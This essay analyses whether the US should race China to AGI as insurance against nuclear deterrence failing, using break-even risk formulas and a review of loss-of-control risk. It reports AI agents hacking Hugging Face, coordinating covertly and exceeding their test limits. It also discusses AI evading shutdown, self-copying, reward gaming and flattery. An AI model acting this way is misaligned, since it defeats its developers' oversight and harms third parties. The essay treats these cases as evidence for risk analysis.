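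American defeats by much weaker opponents suggest that even an overwhelmingly powerful country can't easily control others. Winter-Levy mentions Vietnam and the Taliban, and Mateusz adds Iraq, where the United States quickly overthrew the government but failed to build the political order it wanted. Mateusz's most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen to a few hundred people live with stone-age technology. They have responded violently to attempts at contact, and outsiders have not been able to impose their will on them by morally acceptable means.

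The argument depends on the words "acceptable moral cost", since a modern army could obviously kill or remove the islanders. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan because it was unwilling to accept further losses, not because it had run out of weapons. A government that cared less about deaths, or that could send machines instead of soldiers, would not face the same limit. The defeats are good evidence that a winner would struggle to govern a hostile country. They are poor evidence that it could not extort one, because China wouldn't have to remake American society to dictate American foreign policy.

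Supporters of racing can also reply that a leader who expects an advantage to vanish has more reason to use it. Rendall and colleagues note that states have turned to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* retells the early nuclear age as a fable about computers, in which the experts think their eastern rival will need another decade or more to copy the technology. Leaders who believe they have only seven months may feel less able to wait than leaders who believe they have ten years.

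*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike beats waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the loss from attacking whether or not it succeeds. Striking beats waiting if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*. If *D* is 100, *I* is 1 and *p* is 0.9, victory has to be worth about 12. The formula assumes that waiting brings no loss. If waiting would bring an expected loss of 5 because the rival would catch up, victory only has to be worth about 7. But if *p* is 0.5, the same loss lowers the required value only from 102 to 92. A vanishing advantage is therefore most dangerous when a leader is already confident that the attack would work.

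History gives the reply only limited support. Mateusz points out that the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was catching up, or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when North Korea was close to getting the bomb. Either attack would have risked heavy retaliation against American allies, if not the United States itself. A leader who believed that AI had removed that risk might decide differently.

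### How would an American victory pay out?

American restraint is weak evidence of what China would do with a victory, but somewhat better evidence of what the United States would do with one. Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing offer no advice beyond getting there first. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list some of the remaining steps for an American national project, which would have to keep its lead, turn it into a decisive advantage, and avoid both a war and an authoritarian power grab. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so they are not neutral. But supporters of racing also need to explain how the project would accomplish these steps.

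Hardening the American deterrent would be the most direct protection. AI could look for flaws in command networks, help design quieter submarines, and predict how a Chinese system might find them. The United States could do this without reaching AGI first, since a defender only has to leave the attacker in doubt about whether a strike would succeed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about AI by imagining systems at numbered levels of capability. A country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one with level 29. If this is right, the United States only has to avoid falling far behind, which is much easier than coming first.

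A fast takeoff makes this less reassuring. If AI went from level 15 to level 30 in six months, a country six months behind would be fifteen levels behind. The leader would still have only six months to turn its better software into a military advantage before its rival made the same jump. But people who expect a very fast takeoff have a reason to want to be first that doesn't apply if progress is gradual.

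To disarm or coerce China, the United States would have to build AGI first, probably by a wide margin. If AGI can defeat nuclear deterrents in general, losing the race would be disastrous, but American AGI might be able to defeat China's deterrent, so winning would have some value as insurance. However, the United States would have to attack a nuclear power, or convince it that an attack was coming.

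Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes, proposed a milder plan in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer to accept the same offer. This might work without a war, but China would have to stay behind long enough to feel isolated. Mateusz doubts that it would, since Chinese companies have not been far behind American ones. He also argues that racing for a lead is pointless if the United States would never act on it. This is a fair objection to any plan that depends on coercion, but it goes too far, because a lead could still help with hardening and bargaining.

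The United States could instead try to stop China's project, perhaps with a cyberattack. Mateusz discusses Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. It took years to prepare, and much of the work was gathering intelligence and creating the conditions for the attack, which he thinks will be harder to automate with AI than writing code. China also has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran, and would guard its project closely. A country that is behind in the race can also attack data centres, but to keep China from ever building AGI, the United States would need a lasting lead, because it would have to act again whenever China rebuilt.

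If the United States won and did none of these things, both countries would probably end up with AGI. Katzke and Futerman think that rivals could keep rough parity if progress were gradual, and China might also close a gap by stealing the trained model. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in much the same way. It won the race to the bomb by four years, lost part of its lead to espionage, and then spent four decades deterring a rival with the same weapons. In this case, winning the race to AGI would protect the United States only until China caught up. A country that came second could reach the same balance if it stayed safe until it caught up.

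So the case for coming first is much narrower than the case for keeping up. Someone who wants the American deterrent to keep working has reason to invest in AI, submarines and command networks, and to worry about falling years behind. But they need the United States to win only if takeoff will be so fast that even a close second is hopelessly outmatched. Someone who wants to disarm China, or to prevent it from ever having AGI, needs the United States to win however fast takeoff is, and then to act on the victory.

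### Could winning end American democracy?

An American victory might also destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI able to overpower foreign militaries would give the people who controlled it decisive power over the rest of their country. Those people might be the managers of one company, the leader of a government project or a part of the national security establishment. They could stage a coup much more easily, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Racing would add to the danger because the developers would work quickly, in secret and without public input.

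Barnett and Scher reach a similar judgement. They subjectively rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global authoritarian regime, as high for an American national project, even though the project is meant to prevent authoritarian rule. They rate the risk as medium for each of the three alternatives they consider, including continued development by private companies.

Defenders of racing often appeal to the US Constitution. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, stresses that the founders divided power among Congress, the president and the courts. Defenders could add that presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for about 80 years without becoming dictators, but a president can't use a nuclear weapon to arrest a judge or close a newspaper. A coup needs soldiers and police who will follow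 orders, and ASI could replace them. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an ASI would have to obey moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders.

Defenders of racing have a stronger argument when they compare the danger of a Chinese victory with that of an American one. If China overcame the American deterrent, it would probably end American self-government, whereas an American victory only might, which is a good reason not to treat the two as equally bad. But the danger from an American victory, like most dangers of racing, exists even if the deterrent would have held, so only the danger from China has to be multiplied by the chance that the deterrent fails.

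Suppose the nuclear deterrent had a 10 per cent chance of failing if the United States came second, and American democracy had an 80 per cent chance of ending if the deterrent failed. Coming second would then carry an 8 per cent chance of losing democracy to China. If racing raised the chance of a takeover at home by more than eight percentage points, it would make American democracy less likely to survive, even if it guaranteed victory.

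Nobody knows how much racing would add to the danger of concentrated power. A slower American programme would also concentrate power if it succeeded, so only the extra danger from haste and secrecy counts against racing. A government could reduce that danger by dividing control of the system among several institutions, with real oversight from Congress and the courts. But those arrangements would take time to design and test, and a government that believes it is months from defeat will be reluctant to delay for them.

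## How large must the chance be before racing pays?

Racing makes sense as insurance only if it removes more danger than it adds. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop ASI and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. The example treats those two outcomes as equally bad, so the United States faces a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome if it builds ASI and a 20 per cent chance if it stops. A government that cared above all about its own survival would build it.

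Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, use the example to show why a government might knowingly risk human extinction. But the example is generous to supporters of racing, because in it American nuclear weapons would be useless against a Chinese ASI, while the premise of the insurance argument is only that they might be.

### Adding the nuclear deterrent

To include the deterrent, the calculation needs five chances:

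- *a* is the chance that racing ends with the United States losing control of its own AGI.
- *w* is the extra chance of a catastrophic war that racing creates.
- *c* is the chance that China builds AGI if the United States doesn't race.
- *b* is the chance that China loses control of its AGI.
- *p* is the chance that, if China keeps control, it overcomes the American deterrent and dominates the United States.

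For now, suppose that all these catastrophes are equally bad and that the United States always wins if it races. Racing then carries a risk of about *a* + *w*. If the United States doesn't race, it is in danger only if China builds AGI. China might then lose control, with chance *b*, or keep control and dominate, with chance (1 − *b*)*p*. So racing pays when

*a* + *w* < *c* × (*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*).

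Rearranging this gives the break-even value of *p*, above which racing pays:

*p* = ((*a* + *w*) / *c* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Katzke and Futerman's example sets *a* at 10 per cent, *c* at 20 per cent and *p* at 100 per cent. Suppose instead that *p* is unknown, that China has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that racing adds no risk of war. Racing is then worthwhile only if *p* is more than about 44 per cent. People who think the deterrent would probably hold could easily put *p* below that, and on these figures they should not race.

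The break-even value depends heavily on *c*. If China has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI when the United States holds back, the break-even value falls to about 7 per cent, which is low enough for reasonable people to disagree about whether *p* exceeds it. The illustrative figures of 3 and 12 per cent for a disarming strike fall on either side of it.

Much of the fall to 7 per cent comes from the chance that China loses control of its AGI, not from nuclear weapons. With *c* at 60 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, holding back already carries a 6 per cent chance that China builds AGI and loses control of it. Domination by China only has to add four percentage points to match the 10 per cent risk from racing. If China were certain to keep control, the break-even value would be about 17 per cent. If China had a 20 per cent chance of losing control of any AGI it built, racing would be the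 safer choice even if the American deterrent could never fail. That reason to race is separate from the insurance argument, and it depends on the United States being more likely than China to keep control of AGI, even while racing.

Racing could also make AGI harder to control. If *a* doubles to 20 per cent while *c* stays at 60 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, the break-even value of *p* rises from 7 to about 26 per cent.

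Supporters of racing can fairly object that the formula compares racing with not building AGI at all. The United States could also lose control of an AGI that it built slowly, so only the risk added by racing should count against it. If the chance of losing control is 3 per cent in a careful programme and 10 per cent in a race, racing adds seven percentage points, and the break-even value falls from about 7 to about 2 per cent. However, a careful programme might also finish before China's, which would lower *c* and raise the break-even value again.

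### When the rival will build AGI anyway

The formula favours racing most when China is certain to build AGI (*c* is 100 per cent) and each country is equally likely to lose control (*a* equals *b*). In that case, if racing adds no risk of war, it is worthwhile for any value of *p* above zero.

In the payoff formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first country to deploy AGI gains most of the economic benefit if the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intended. If it isn't, the country suffers its share of a global disaster. If a rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system, the country would face the same expected loss from the disaster whether it deployed first or waited. The size of the disaster would therefore not affect its choice, even if the disaster were human extinction.

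Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a similar objection to their case against racing. If the rival races anyway, most of the dangers of a race will already exist, and joining in may add little to them. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is. This answer is reasonable, but it makes their case depend on *c* staying well below 100 per cent, and an American race could itself raise *c*.

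### What if the United States loses the race?

Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. Let *q* be the chance that it wins if it races. If it loses, China has AGI first, and the United States faces the same danger from it as if it had never raced. If *a* now means the chance of losing control after winning, racing pays when

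*w* + *qa* < (*c* − (1 − *q*)) × (*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*).

The term *c* − (1 − *q*) is how much racing lowers the chance that China gets AGI first. With *c* at 60 per cent and *q* at 70 per cent, racing lowers that chance from 60 to 30 per cent. If *a* and *b* are both 10 per cent, the break-even value of *p* is about 15 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic war raises it to about 22 per cent.

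The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. The last column shows the break-even value if losing control is three times as bad as a catastrophic war or domination by China.

| Case | *a* | *w* | *c* | *b* | *q* | Break-even *p*, all equally bad | Break-even *p*, loss of control three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China unlikely to build AGI | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 100% | 44% | Racing never pays |
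| China likely to build AGI | 10% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 100% | 7% | 22% |
| Racing doubles the risk of losing control | 20% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 100% | 26% | 78% |
| The United States might lose the race | 10% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 70% | 15% | 44% |
| Racing might also cause a war | 10% | 2% | 60% | 10% | 70% | 22% | 52% |

Small risks matter more when the United States might lose the race. If *c* is 60 per cent, each extra percentage point of war risk raises the break-even value by about two points when the United States is certain to win, and by nearly four when it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Any other danger that racing adds has the same effect, including a takeover of the American government by the people who control the AGI.

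Racing can make a Chinese AGI more likely. In Katzke and Futerman's example, China has a 20 per cent chance of building ASI if the United States stops. If the United States races with a 70 per cent chance of winning, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing to China, so not racing would be safer. With their figures, the United States needs about an 89 per cent chance of winning for racing to be worthwhile, even if its deterrent is certain to fail. This problem doesn't arise in the example because the United States is about to finish. A government deciding whether to begin a race of several years has much less reason to assume that it will win.

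Winning might also fail to remove the danger, since China could build AGI later or steal the American model. Suppose the United States always wins but winning removes only half of the danger from China. With *a* and *b* at 10 per cent and *c* at 60 per cent, the break-even value rises from about 7 to about 26 per cent, the same as if racing doubled the risk of losing control.

### Is extinction worse than subjugation?

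So far, the calculation has mostly treated all catastrophes as equally bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also group AI takeover, the misuse of AI for world domination and preventive war together. They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad morally. Grouping these outcomes is a sensible way to show that a race is dangerous in several ways. But an AI takeover might kill everyone, which would be far worse than a war that killed 100 million people and left most of humanity alive.

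Katzke and Futerman get their equal ranking from defensive realism, the theory that states act mainly to survive. Under that theory, being completely at an enemy's mercy and human extinction are both worst-case outcomes for a state. The ranking makes more sense for a state than for its citizens, because people in a conquered country are still alive, and they or their descendants might one day be free.

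Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, thought extinction would be far worse than conquest. When scientists feared that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending humanity, according to a 1959 article that Katzke and Futerman quote. But he did accept some risk, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives his limit as three in a million. If the bomb had lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, this limit would imply that he considered extinction about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. However, the paper dates the exchange to after Germany's defeat, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about the Nazis. If the date is right, the limit shows little about how Compton weighed extinction against conquest.

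The ranking matters even at ratios far below 33,000. Suppose that half of all losses of control would kill everyone, that the other half would be no worse than subjugation, and that extinction is five times as bad as subjugation. Losing control would then be three times as bad as subjugation on average, as in the last column of the table. With *c* at 20 per cent, that would rule out racing even if the American deterrent were certain to fail, as would any ratio above 2.25.

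The Cold War phrase "better dead than Red" reverses Compton's ranking. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship enforced by robots might think it worse than extinction. If losing control is half as bad as subjugation, the break-even value with *c* at 60 per cent falls from about 7 to about 4 per cent. A high ratio can also support racing if the United States is much better than China at controlling AGI. When *a* is smaller than *c* times *b*, racing lowers the total chance that anyone loses control, so the worse extinction is, the stronger the case for racing.

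Leaders might accept a large risk of extinction even if they think it worse than defeat. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario in which military leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they build them and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. It suggests that rational leaders might build the weapons. With these numbers, they should refuse only if they think extinction is more than about ten times as bad as defeat, and people at war often see defeat as the end of everything they care about.

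In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include the ranking in a game between two countries that can each race or pause. If the winner takes everything, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely 0. An uncontrolled ASI is worth −*C*, where *C* is zero for someone who thinks this outcome is no worse than losing to the rival. They assume that a racing country has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, while a pausing country has none.

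Suppose the two countries are equally capable and luck plays only a small part. By the paper's formulas, racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Pausing is still the better choice if *C* is at least about 1.6 when the rival pauses, or at least about 8.9 when the rival races. When luck matters more, racing improves the odds less, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A country therefore needs a much stronger aversion to extinction to pause against a racing rival than against a pausing one.

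The model favours pausing in one respect, because a country that pauses against an equally capable racing rival still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning when luck plays only a small part. That chance is plausible for a country that slows down to make its AI safer, but not for one that stops completely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The formulas are still useful because they show how much the answer depends on a value judgement that supporters of racing often leave unstated.

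### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The break-even formula follows the expected-value rule. A government guesses the chance of each outcome as best it can, multiplies it by how bad that outcome would be, and chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. The rule's weakness is that it gives a made-up number as much weight as one backed by good evidence. Decision theorists call it "deep uncertainty" when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them, and some prefer other rules in such cases.

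Worst-case reasoning ignores probabilities. A government compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is less bad. If extinction is worse than subjugation, this rule can't be used to choose between racing and restraint, because extinction is possible either way. Racing could cause it, and under restraint China could still build AGI and lose control of it.

The United States could instead minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between how a choice turns out and how the best alternative would have turned out. If an American AGI escaped control and China would never have built one, the regret from racing would be the entire loss from extinction. If China's AGI escaped and an American one would have been safe, the regret from not racing would be just as large. This rule therefore also leaves the two choices tied.

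These rules are more useful if a government works with ranges of probabilities instead of everything that it can imagine. Suppose it thinks that *p* is between 1 and 30 per cent and *a* is between 5 and 20 per cent. It also expects to win for certain without any added risk of war, and puts *c* at 60 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent. If all catastrophes are equally bad, the three rules work out as follows:

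- **Expected value.** At the midpoints of the ranges, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5 per cent with racing and about 14 per cent without it.
- **Worst case.** The highest chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent with racing and about 22 per cent without it.
- **Regret.** Racing could turn out to be the wrong choice by up to 13 percentage points, and restraint by up to 17.

All three rules narrowly favour racing. They all favour restraint if the top of the range for *a* is 25 per cent instead of 20, and they favour it by a wide margin if the ranges stay the same but losing control is three times as bad as subjugation. In this example, a government would learn more by examining its ranges and its ranking of the outcomes than by arguing about which rule to use.

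### Why "we can't rule it out" is not enough

Amodei thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence when nobody can be sure it would work. Rendall and colleagues reason similarly about AI itself. They argue that even someone who thinks warnings about losing control of AGI are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them, because the potential harm is so large. If high stakes and doubt are enough to justify precaution against a Chinese AGI, they also justify precaution against an American one.

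The same is true of dangers that people can't yet describe. Rendall and colleagues criticise Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be like. A threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, they argue. Their example is viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Supporters of the insurance argument reason this way about unknown weapons, so they should also worry that ASI might escape control in a way nobody has thought of.

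If we can't rule out a Chinese victory over the deterrent, we know only that *p* is above zero, but the break-even value is well above zero in every row of the table. Being unable to rule it out would be enough to justify racing only if the risk from racing were no greater than the chance that China builds AGI and loses control of it.

Assuming higher stakes doesn't by itself justify racing. If domination by China would be a million times worse than any past defeat, and losing control of AI would be just as bad, the factor of a million applies to both outcomes and cancels out. A cautious government has good reason to spend money on reducing both dangers, but before it accepts more of one to reduce the other, it needs some reason to think the one it is reducing is larger.

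## How much does racing raise the risk of losing control of AI?

Racing probably makes a country more likely to lose control of its own AI, but nobody can say by how much. This uncertainty matters to the insurance argument because a difference of a few percentage points could change whether racing passes the break-even test.

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer constrain or correct it, even when it does things they never intended. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Forty per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large threat to humanity's survival or that it posed none.

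Part of the problem is that developers train AI systems with rewards that only roughly measure what the developers want. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the example that AI systems sometimes write code that only looks like a solution. Brundage thinks it is easier to build a system that knows what people want than one that cares about it.

A system with almost any goal could also benefit from gaining resources and avoiding a shutdown. Brundage says it might hack its way out of a computer network to pursue its goal with less interference. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, so pulling the plug might not stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower way to lose control, in which every AI system does what its user wants, but competition pushes companies and governments to hand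 AI more and more decisions until they can't take them back.

### How racing weakens safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask what would happen if racing made AI develop twice as fast. Developers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it. They would also have a reason to move people and computing power from safety research to making AI more capable. If the share of work that went to safety also halved, developers would do a quarter as much safety work on each generation.

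A race might attract more money, which would make up for some of the lost safety work. If the total amount of work doubled, safety work on each generation would fall by half instead of three-quarters. But nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Even a rushed programme might succeed if AGI is easy to control, and a careful one might fail if control is close to impossible. Racing does the most damage if the problem is hard but a few more years of work would solve it.

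Racing also makes it harder to act on warnings from safety tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from Joe Carlsmith in which a developer is safe only while its AI is no more capable than the developer can handle. Tests can show that a developer is about to cross that limit, but this is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer that is afraid of losing to China has a strong reason to continue. Much of AI safety research consists of such tests, so racing makes existing research less useful and leaves less time for new research.

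A country that wants to protect its lead will keep its methods secret, so outsiders can't point out its mistakes. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. An American laboratory that learned how to detect deceptive AI might not share the method, because China could use it to deploy its own systems sooner.

The risk also grows with the number of developers. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will release it. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people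 who dismissed safety concerns, though most of the projects probably had no realistic chance of reaching AGI. In formal models of races, such as one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, competitors can rationally give up some safety to improve their chances of winning.

### Could faster development make AI safer?

There is a reasonable case that safety research could keep pace with a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that results from studying weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, so safety researchers need access to the most capable AI. Advanced AI could also do safety research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and use it to help align more powerful systems. If most useful safety work depends on having advanced AI, a slower programme would delay that work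 too.

But this is mainly an argument for reaching a useful level of AI quickly and then staying there for a long time. In a race, developers are under pressure to use their best AI to build the next system. OpenAI's handling of its own plan is not encouraging. The company promised 20 per cent of its computing power to the team in charge, but broke the promise, according to a news report that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. It disbanded the team in 2024.

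Some of the necessary work also depends on people and institutions. AI can't make legislatures deliberate much faster, and it can't by itself produce an agreement between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a faster race leaves less time for this work, even if it speeds up technical research.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, defends speed for a different reason. She thinks a long period in which countries are unsure about each other's AI could cause dangerous miscalculations, so moving quickly but thoughtfully might be safer. Her proposal depends on openness, including ways to track computing power and audit hardware. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A race for military dominance would probably not be open, so her argument gives little support to racing as insurance.

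### How companies behave under competition

Brundage argues that competition has already led AI companies to cut corners. In 2025, he found that they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but says that if they explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the known problems before release. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

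According to Brundage, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies in 2025 that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies have a sensible reason for such a clause, since a careful company that drops out may leave the field to careless ones. But if every company has one, a single company that lowers its standards frees all the others to do the same.

This evidence comes from commercial competition between mostly American companies, and a race between governments might work differently. A single national project could end the competition among American laboratories and improve their security. It would also raise the stakes, because its leaders would fear losing the country's independence rather than losing customers. The American government has shown little interest in using its power to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump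 administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation, and point to Trump's September 2026 dismissal of calls for a slowdown.

The clearest recent case of AI escaping its limits happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, its AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages there while trying to do well on a test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at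 the time that its agents were attacking another company.

This was a real but limited loss of control. It shows that a leading company can fail to contain its agents or notice what they are doing, and that agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not plan. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios reported that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

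It is much harder to say whether competition caused the attack. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, and Fortune says the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR, the AI testing organisation where two of the three investigators work, says finding the root causes would take much deeper access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much a rushed schedule contributed to the attack, and how much was due to training methods that would have caused trouble on any schedule.

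OpenAI's response is also evidence that competition doesn't always lead to secrecy. The company let outsiders into its offices and published its own 37-page account. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, the victim was another company, which would have made the attack hard to hide. A secret military project that discovered a similar failure on its own network would have less reason to tell anyone.

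The attack also doesn't show what a superintelligence would do. The agents broke rules while pursuing a good test result, which is different from trying to take power permanently. People also found out about the attack and could study it within weeks, which might not be possible with a system much better at hiding its actions. But the attack does make it harder to defend the assumption that developers will reliably notice when their AI gets out of control.

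### Why racing might fail when it matters most

Katzke and Futerman have an argument against racing that doesn't depend on how careless companies are. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall. Instead, they argue that it is more likely, and more harmful, under the conditions that would make winning the race so valuable. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI that could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent would be just as dangerous to the country that built it, if that country lost control.
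2. To dominate the rival, it would also have to outmatch the rival's own AI. This is most likely if AI improves so abruptly that the rival has no time to catch up.
3. Abrupt progress also makes losing control more likely. Methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones.
4. So if a Chinese AGI could defeat the American deterrent, an American AGI built in a race would be unusually hard to control and unusually dangerous if it escaped.

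Racing is least likely to work as insurance when it is most needed, because abrupt progress towards AGI would make both the failure of deterrence and the loss of control more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AGI arrives abruptly. In that case, a Chinese AGI would have a 40 per cent chance of defeating the American deterrent, and a racing United States would have a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its own AGI. If progress is gradual, those chances fall to 2 and 4 per cent respectively. Overall, the United States would have a 10.5 per cent chance of losing control if it raced. But in the cases where its deterrent would have failed, the chance would be about 27 per cent, because most of those cases involve abrupt progress.

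The argument shows that people can't expect abrupt progress when they estimate the danger from China and then assume gradual progress when they estimate the danger from racing. It doesn't prove that the United States should hold back, because China would also find an abrupt AGI hard to control, and a Chinese AGI that escaped could kill Americans too.

This mistake can make racing look far better than it is. Suppose someone is sure that progress will be abrupt and thinks China has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI if the United States holds back. Assume also that all catastrophes are equally bad, that racing guarantees victory and that it adds no risk of war. If this person puts each country's chance of losing control at only 4 per cent, racing carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe and holding back carries about 25 per cent. If abrupt progress raises each country's chance of losing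 control to 30 per cent, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent with racing and about 35 per cent with holding back, so racing is only slightly safer. If China's chance of losing control were only 15 per cent because it was under less pressure, holding back would carry about a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe and would be slightly safer than racing.

### Could controllable AI defeat a deterrent?

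The link between military power and loss of control would be weaker if less capable AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A program that finds submarines in sonar recordings doesn't need goals of its own or the ability to act without supervision, so its owner should be able to control it fairly easily. Pimpale's scenario of falling costs, discussed earlier, doesn't require superintelligence either, and it would take years, which would give developers more time to solve control problems.

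A threat from a narrow military program is a poor reason to race to AGI. If software for analysing sonar could make submarines easy to find, the United States should work on that software and on ways to defeat it, which it could do without building a general system that might escape.

Slow progress in general AI is also less likely to give one country a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to interfere or keep up. Progress would help the case for racing only if it were slow enough for the leading country to keep control of its AI but too fast for rivals to adapt.

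There could be a period in which AI threatens deterrence and people can still control it, because a country that needs to design and build new submarines may take more than ten years to adapt, while a laboratory might need only a year or two to make a new system safe. This is probably the best case for supporters of racing, but it depends on safety problems being fairly easy to solve. Someone who relies on it should not also rely on a sudden intelligence explosion.

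Cyberattack is a less helpful example for them. An AI that could break into a heavily guarded nuclear command network would probably also be good at breaking out of the network its developers use to contain it. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's agents were nowhere near being able to disable a nuclear arsenal, but their attack shows that the two tasks require overlapping skills.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

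Supporters of racing can reply that the country in front has room to slow down. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it to get safety right. It could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin, and that the United States would then almost certainly rush ahead. With a two-year lead, it would have time to deal with problems as they came up. If he is right, people who worry about losing control should want the United States to be further ahead.

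This is the strongest safety argument for racing, and it is clearly right that a developer with no competitor close behind has less reason to take risks. But for the plan to work, the United States would need to know roughly how large its lead was, be willing to use it, and keep China from closing the gap in the meantime.

The lead would be difficult to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If Pimpale is right that the American lead is about seven months, a six-month pause would leave the United States one month ahead, but if the true lead is four months, it would put China two months ahead. A government afraid of this mistake would keep most of its lead in reserve, so it would have much less time for safety than the lead suggests.

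A president who agreed with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a few months could be decisive would also be reluctant to give up six months of it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would even want to. They say it has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

China could also catch up by stealing the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale for security at AI companies, on which only the top level would reliably stop a determined and well-funded government. They say experts generally put the companies at level two or three, and that moving up to level four or five would take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner warns that China could overtake the United States during the intelligence explosion by stealing an automated AI researcher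 and using it less cautiously. A pause would be especially risky after such a theft, because China could keep working while the original developer stopped.

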